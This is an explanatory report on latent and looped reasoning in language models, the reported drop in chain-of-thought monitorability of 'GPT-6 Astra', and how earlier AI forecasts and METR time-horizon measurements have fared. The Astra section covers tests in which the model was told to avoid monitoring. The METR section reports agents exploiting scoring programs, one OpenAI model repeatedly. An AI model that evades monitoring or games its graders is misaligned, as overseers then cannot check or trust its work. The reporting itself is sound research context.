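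| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Written steps trained away (Deng's method) | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

On GSM8K, Coconut used about 8 tokens and latent steps per problem, compared with 25 tokens for a written chain of thought, but it was almost nine points less accurate. On ProsQA, it was far more accurate than a written chain. Hao and colleagues examined which continuations the model gave high probability after a latent step and found several branches still open, as in a parallel search. Coconut may work this way, but parallel search in latent steps can't be necessary for a high score on ProsQA, since Deng's method did slightly better there without any latent steps.

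A later method, CODI, has one model solve each problem both in text and in latent steps. It trains the latent version to reach an internal state similar to the text version's just before the answer. CODI scores higher than Coconut on GSM8K.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the text but does more work on each token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model in three parts. Two layers (P) read the input, a block of four layers (R) runs over and over, and two final layers (C) turn the result into a prediction:

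$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ starts as random noise, and the block sees the input $e$ again on every loop. During training, the number of loops, $r$, varied randomly around an average of 32. With 32 loops, the network is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. After training, a user can choose $r$. Scores on easy tests levelled off after a few loops, while GSM8K scores kept improving for longer.

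Looping saves memory because the layers share parameters, but each loop takes as much computation as running the same number of separate layers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs its layers twice and might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model, at a lower cost.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, far more than Geiping's model was. With four loops, they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Looping did not increase the number of facts the models could store, but it made them better at combining facts, as expected from the explanation for the two-hop failures. They performed worse when run for more loops than in training, so looping doesn't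 automatically give a model unlimited depth.

A model that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the theoretical limit on a single pass applies to it. To track any number of cup swaps without writing out steps, a model would need more loops for longer lists, though the number of loops could grow slowly.

### Small networks that refine an answer

Two much smaller systems drew attention in 2025 by doing well on puzzles with almost no parameters. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the start-up Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million. It combines a fast module, with state $z_L$, and a slow one, with state $z_H$, which updates once for every T updates of the fast one:

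$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \ \text{ every } T \text{ steps}$$

An outer loop then repeats the procedure up to 16 times, starting each run from where the last one ended. Sapient reported a score of 40.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, higher than some large reasoning models scored at the time.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize confirmed a lower score of 32% on hidden tasks and tested which parts of the system contributed to its performance. The two-speed design mattered little, since a plain transformer of similar size came within about five points. The outer loop mattered much more, with a second pass alone adding 13 points. HRM also trains on the example grids of the tasks it is tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on those grids alone, it reached 31% on the public tasks, compared with 41% with all the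 training data. Most of its score therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles rather than from a general skill learned on other puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) that worked. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes TRM as a single two-layer network with seven million parameters that stores a current answer y and a scratch state z. The network updates z six times using the question, y and z, then uses z to update y, and repeats. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for HRM.

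Neither HRM nor TRM is a language model, and Sudoku, mazes and ARC each need a separately trained network. Their results support the idea that repeated refinement can substitute for model size on a narrow kind of puzzle, but they can't show whether the same holds for open-ended problems in language.

### Why written steps are hard to replace

Training on text is fast because the whole text is known beforehand, so all positions can be trained in parallel. Each latent step, however, depends on the result of the previous pass. A Coconut chain with n latent steps therefore needs n + 1 sequential passes, and the training signal has to travel back through all of them. Geiping and colleagues reduced the computation by sending the training signal back through only the last eight loops.

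Training can also go wrong in ways that ordinary transformers avoid. Two of Geiping's early large runs failed. In one, the vectors at different positions became almost identical, and in the other the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. Coconut also doesn't reliably improve with size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a released Coconut model based on Llama 3.2 scored 21.2% on GSM8K, compared with 34.1% for the GPT-2 version, which is an eighth of the size.

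Tokens may also keep small errors from building up. Picking one of 128,000 tokens removes small deviations, much as digital copying does, whereas a small error in a vector can carry into the next step and grow.

Latent reasoning also lacks human examples to imitate, whereas people have written enormous numbers of worked solutions in text. Deng's method and Coconut both avoid this problem by training on written steps and gradually removing them. When Hao and colleagues left out this gradual schedule, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, worse than answering directly. But a model that learns only to compress written solutions is unlikely to find methods better suited to vectors than to words, and those methods would be the main reason to want a wider channel.

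Less legible reasoning makes a model harder to supervise but doesn't make it less accurate, so benchmark scores don't reflect the loss. Companies also have a financial incentive to accept less legible reasoning. In earlier OpenAI research described by Inc. Russia, a smaller model with a long chain sometimes matched a stronger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which becomes expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

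### Reinforcement learning on latent steps

Written reasoning improved greatly once developers rewarded correct answers instead of training models to imitate solutions. Latent reasoning has been slower to improve because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward. GRPO and similar algorithms make the steps of a successful attempt more probable, which works for text because the model assigns each token a probability. A latent step $h_t = f(x, h_{<t})$ has no such probability. The model also computes the same vector every time it gets the same input, so there are no alternative attempts to compare.

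You and colleagues proposed a way round this in July 2026, which they call SLPO. It makes the latent steps random by switching off a few of the network's units on each run, a standard technique known as dropout. At every latent step the software runs the network four times with different units off, and takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the resulting vectors. It then scores the vector that the attempt actually used as if it had come from a bell curve with that mean and variance:

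$$\log \tilde{\pi}(h_t) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{\lVert h_t - \mu_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Here d is the number of entries in the vector. This score replaces a token's probability. Training moves the mean towards the vector an attempt used if the answer was correct, and away from it if the answer was wrong.

Earlier latent reasoners always took the same number of steps, so SLPO adds a small component that gives a probability $\rho_t$ of stopping after each one. The chance of stopping at exactly step t is

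$$P(\tau = t) = \rho_t \prod_{k<t} (1 - \rho_k)$$

Before reinforcement learning begins, the software cuts off each sampled attempt at every allowed length and checks the resulting answer. It then trains the component to stop at lengths that give correct answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts both the vectors and the stopping times.

The main tests used Coconut and CODI models that other groups had released. These are the GSM8K results before and after SLPO:

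| Model | One answer | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 34.1% → 35.6% | 49.1% → 51.6% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.3% → 42.8% | 54.4% → 56.7% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 21.2% → 22.4% | 38.1% → 41.9% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 | 55.2% → 55.3% | 67.5% → 70.3% |

With written chains, RLVR usually raises first-attempt accuracy a lot and sometimes lowers the score over many attempts. SLPO did nearly the reverse. This may be partly because the models were tested with dropout off for single answers and on for the 16 attempts. Since SLPO trains under dropout, some of its gain over many attempts could come from greater robustness to missing units rather than better reasoning.

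The stopping component learned to spend more steps on harder problems. CODI with SLPO also scored 1.2 points higher on GSM8K than the same Llama model trained on written solutions, with 75% fewer steps. But the limit was 12 latent steps, the main tests were all school arithmetic, and these results show nothing like R1-Zero's progress on competition problems. Reinforcement learning on Ouro's looped models also gave no significant gain over fine-tuning. The Ouro paper attributes this partly to fast-sampling software, which expects every token to pass through the same number of layers.

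### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved Astra's performance and would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo noted that he neither gave details nor denied that Astra uses recurrent depth.

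OpenAI has been firmer about the effect on monitoring than about the architecture. In its system card, as quoted by Understanding AI, OpenAI says that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid monitoring, and that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

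That last statement fits a model that runs its layers twice, but it also fits an ordinary model with more layers, so it doesn't confirm the report. It does rule out running a GPT-4-sized stack of layers anywhere near 32 times, the number of loops in Geiping's model. Doubling the depth could still matter. On a strictly sequential calculation, it at best doubles the number of steps a model can do in one pass. On a problem like the cups, where each round of merging halves what is left, it could in principle square the number of swaps the model can handle.

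Other accounts differ on how certain it is that Astra uses recurrent depth. Understanding AI describes it as a feature of Astra, while Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, refers to "architecture rumors". Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, uses the term "neuralese", a nickname for dense internal code that a model uses in place of words. The term fits Coconut better than recurrent depth, because a looped model still writes ordinary tokens between passes and Astra still needs a chain of thought for harder problems.

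There is better evidence that Astra can do more reasoning without writing out its steps. Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In terms of accuracy, if Fable 5.1 solved half of such tasks, Astra would solve about 90%, and if Fable 5.1 solved a tenth, Astra would solve about half.

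Whether the architecture explains this is disputed. According to The Stack, OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop in monitorability, and linked the drop to Astra's ability to do tasks without verbalising them. But OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability, so the architecture could have contributed indirectly. A better base model could also have improved it, so Astra's shorter chains don't show that it loops its layers.

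Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI has reported the decline in Astra's monitorability. Critics are more worried about later models, since a developer that gains from a little looping has a reason to try more. OpenAI has already moved on to GPT-6.2, whose system cards it mentions in *How we measure alignment*.

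## How earlier forecasts turned out

People were forecasting machine reasoning years before language models could do much of it, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against results. Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low on mathematics. Some later forecasts have been too high and others too low, usually by less.

### What reasoning would require

In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (DL), gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". On one slide he asked whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough. Three days later, in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he listed what deep learning still lacked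 for human-level AI, including the step from System 1 to System 2 and the ability to handle data unlike the training data.

Bengio gave no date or probability, so only the direction of his claims can be graded, and it was largely right. In his abstract, he named attention and reinforcement learning among the advances that were opening the way to reasoning and planning, and DeepSeek's R1 relies on both. He was less accurate about the details. He expected new architectures, and in the later part of the abstract, on NeurIPS's website, he proposed explicit causal variables, reusable modules and a "consciousness prior", which assumes that each high-level dependency involves only a few variables. DeepSeek's recipe has none of these as separate components. Researchers still dispute how well models handle unfamiliar problems.

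Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that if scaling trends continued, increasing budgets and parameter counts would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and the field would probably need new algorithms. They extrapolated that 40% accuracy on MATH would take about 10^35 parameters. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, about 10^23 times fewer.

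Minerva's result is consistent with the paper's extrapolation, which assumed that methods would stay the same. Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its steps, and its 50.3% score came from a vote among many solutions. PaLM was also about three times the size of GPT-3, but on the paper's trend, the larger size alone would have added little to the score. The paper was right that new methods were needed, but people who took this to mean that progress would be slow were proved wrong within 15 months. At least one person had told the researchers that the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

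### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts in 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. The actual score was 50.3% in 2022, close to the forecast for 2025, and 69.6% in 2023.

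Forecasters also gave a 90% confidence interval for each 2022 result. The scores on MATH and on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell outside their intervals (the MMLU score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%). Results on two image and video benchmarks fell inside theirs. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of robustness to deliberately altered images. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* adds that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

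Part of the miss might be due to weak incentives, since prizes averaged only about $20 per participant for each question, and to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some of the ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. Even this group gave about a 75% chance that the score would still be below 50.3%, the level models reached in 2022.

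A better explanation is that the forecasters had little relevant evidence. The known results came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 with a few examples, without chains of thought or voting. Low scores from these two set-ups were weak evidence of how a third might perform, so the forecasters had reason to give much wider ranges.

By 2023, forecasters had overcorrected. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast was 76.3%, with half of its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that range. Forecasters may have been thinking of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which had reported 78% on a sample of MATH that year.

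### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), high-school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. They have four and a half hours on each of two days to work on three problems. Solutions must be proofs, so guessing the correct final answer earns few points.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared in late 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised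 his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked about the same achievement in a 2022 tournament. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave the eventual outcome an 8.6% chance, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. The median public forecast for the year of the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

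In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled that in 2021, as Steinhardt's student, he had predicted that models would score only 30% on MATH by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

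### Whether the 2025 results met the terms

The forecasts drew on an earlier proposal, the *IMO Grand Challenge*, whose rules were stricter than the terms Christiano later set out on the prediction market Manifold, in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

| | Grand Challenge | Christiano's terms | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Formal, checked by Lean | Formal or ordinary language | Ordinary language |
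| Time | 4.5 hours for three problems | The same | The same |
| Partial credit | None | None | Not needed for gold |
| System | Open-source, public before the contest | Fixed before the contest | Unreleased models |
| Grading | By software | By the company, if defensible | By IMO graders (Google) or three former medallists (OpenAI) |

The results therefore met the terms of the bet but not those of the Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule from the start because it could make the forecast fail even if the ability existed. The Manifold question resolved in December, and according to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed that the outcome was yes.

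The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team can look much stronger than it is if it gets extra time, works in parallel, submits only its best solution or quietly withdraws after a bad day. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. These differences in conditions are a good reason not to rank the models against each other or against students. They matter less for the bet, since Christiano allowed a system to write many proofs and choose one to submit. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints, which his terms did not rule out. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, so the outcome does not depend on OpenAI's own grading.

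Neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Google's AlphaProof had solved a hard problem in 2024, but with more time than contestants get. So the event that Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal owed a lot to that year's problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the sixth problem 50 for difficulty and the other five between 5 and 25. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. If one of the five easier problems had been a typical hard one, the same models might have missed gold. Epoch AI does see progress in reliability, because each model submitted one proof per problem and its proofs for those five had no logical gaps.

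Before the contest, Christiano gave two reasons why his forecast might have been too low. He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought an AI would most likely win gold if a traditional theorem prover got lucky with an easy set of problems. The problems were easy, but language models solved them.

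Others also misjudged which method would succeed first. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), Jason Rute wrote that he had been 99% sure that the first computer solutions to the challenge would be formal proofs, but had lowered this to 80% because of Minerva. The first gold-medal results announced were in ordinary language, although Harmonic, a company whose system writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems.

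### What one outcome can show

The Brier score is a standard measure of how far probabilities were from what happened. For N forecasts it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Olympiad forecasts would have scored as follows with each outcome:

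| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score, given gold | Score if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| FRI experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q but states p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

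which is lowest when p equals q.

Yudkowsky had the best score on this event, but he did much worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. If the models had failed on one more problem, his score would have been the worst of the four. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about one in twelve of their 8% events happen.

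The outcome was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% as under Christiano's of 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky's judgement by a factor of two. This equals the one bit of credit that Christiano had said in advance a Yudkowsky win would be worth. A failure would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. If 16% were the right figure for a whole series of such questions, it would take about 90 independent questions, on average, to favour it over 8% by 20 to 1. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with human forecasters on 464 questions, which is a far better basis for judging skill than a single outcome.

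AI benchmarks are a poor source of independent questions. Across FRI's four resolved questions on AI scores (MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, and the Olympiad), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. These may not be four separate mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

### Arguments about where the method would lead

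Forum writers argued about the same future, mostly without numbers. In 2022, one was struck by how much models could do despite the limit on a single forward pass, and expected them to do much more once developers got them to reason in small written steps. The writer thought no other breakthrough might be needed. This forecast got the direction right when chain-of-thought prompting was only months old. Whether another breakthrough was needed depends on whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards counts as one. It is too early to judge the writer's median date for artificial general intelligence, which was about 2030.

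In 2024 *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argued that if language models can't reason in general, powerful AI is at least one major discovery away and short timelines are less plausible. The author gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving on block-stacking and ARC puzzles as they scaled. They did improve, although training to reason probably contributed more than size. The author also gave a 65% chance that the current architecture would eventually do original AI research, but declined to bet either way at those odds. This second forecast is more important, but it can't be graded because, as the author admitted, the claim had no real test.

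Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, argued that training a model to predict the next token makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible. A commenter replied that attention lets a model prepare at one position for tokens it will write much later, and Wyeth agreed that this undermined an important part of his argument. He still did not expect methods based on sampling long chains of reasoning to work, because they would need goal-directed thinking that he suspected nobody knew how to train effectively.

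That was in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. Wyeth's expectation about mathematics proved wrong within five months. He had said that a correct and at least somewhat new paper in mathematics or theoretical physics, with a language model as its main contributor, would completely change his mind. In mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* described news of "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI". This seems close to what he asked for, although the description doesn't include how much people contributed to each proof.

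Wyeth also thought that progress had become slower than it was from GPT-2 to GPT-4, though he later conceded that he may have put this too strongly. The claim is hard to grade. One commenter noted that the gaps between the first four GPT models had roughly doubled each time (248, 469 and 1,020 days), which would put GPT-5 in September 2028. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but another commenter had already warned that the product with that name would not be the hundredfold larger model that the earlier naming implied. A third calculated that companies could train with about 2,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2028 and had not yet reached 100 times, so it was too early to say that scaling had failed. Scores on ARC-AGI and other benchmarks have risen since then, which counts against a general levelling off but doesn't show what larger pretrained models would have achieved without training to reason.

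### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the best results of the year:

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
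| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores predate OpenAI's o3, which raised SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%. Forecasters who had seen those results had a much easier job. Even so, expecting FrontierMath to rise from 24% to 40% within a year took more confidence in rapid progress than most people had shown in 2021. Of the five, only SWE-bench Verified had a median forecast that was too high. Because o3 had already reached 71.7%, forecasters may have expected the remaining bugs to be easier to fix than they were.

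*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, expected even faster progress. Its forecasters later judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months. This error is small compared with that of the MATH forecasts, where models reached in one year a level they were expected to reach in four.

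Companies have missed their own targets too. In February 2025, someone asked Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, whether GPT-5 would be separate models behind a router or something more fully combined. He replied "Unified", according to a comment under Wyeth's post, but GPT-5 launched that August with a router that chose between models. A looser prediction by OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu turned out better. In July 2025, she said she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the following year.

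Some forecasts for 2026 have already turned out too low. FRI's median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, but the score on one problem set was 33%. A result on one set may not settle the forecast, but it suggests another underestimate. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's January predictions of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

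### Why benchmark forecasts are a limited guide

FRI's tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. On those 38, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

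The participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore need a more specific explanation than pessimism about technology. One possibility is that new methods broke the trend on MATH.

Forecasts are easiest to grade when they concern tests with fixed questions and clear answers, and reinforcement learning also works best on this kind of problem. A record made up mostly of such tests therefore probably overstates how badly people underestimate AI at other work. Forecasts about more realistic outcomes are harder to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's earlier prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous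 when she looked closely.

Accuracy on benchmark forecasts is also a poor guide to who is right on larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. Its next group of questions, including several on AI's economic effects, resolves in 2030.

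## How much confidence current forecasts deserve

Many forecasts of what reasoning models will do in 2027 or 2028 extend a single trend, the growing length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Since November 2026, forecasters have also had outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Both support the view that progress is fast, but they are much weaker evidence of when it will reach any particular level.

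### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

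1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.
4. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

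The curve in the third step has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) published these estimates in January, after enlarging its set of tasks:

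| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering some recent estimates by up to 20%.

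### One extrapolation, three dates

Suppose someone wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. METR's January data give three doubling times, depending on which models the fit includes:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
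| All since 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by 13 months. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only six hours, each date would be one doubling time later, or 3 to 6.5 months.

The reason to use the shortest window is that developers began training models to reason in 2024, so older models reflect a different method. But some of the gain from this training may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches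 half, further growth has to come mostly from increasing total computation.

The choice of tasks may also have made recent progress look greater than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

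Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it probably made the trend look faster there. But it can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a doubling about every 97 days. Although that rate comes from only two models, it suggests the fast growth continued beyond the easy tasks.

### Errors at the long end

The trend is least certain for long tasks, where forecasters need it most. METR's set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times are estimates. Changing the tasks in January raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. It also cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the May figure for Mythos Preview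 can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. An agent may pass a task by exploiting the scoring program or finding hidden information. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model did so repeatedly. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and can change their scores. Any way of scoring a run with cheating can mislead, because the model might or might not have solved the task honestly. With so few long tasks, a few of these decisions can greatly change a model's time horizon. METR described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

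In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

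### Half the time or four times in five

Few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks of up to 18 minutes, and 99% on tasks of up to about 20 seconds. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since METR says that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

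METR has found that its 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, which would mean that dependable work follows after a fixed delay. OpenAI's records of its own research work are less encouraging. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

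A curve of METR's form through each pair of figures gives a rough idea of the task length at other success rates:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in autumn | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

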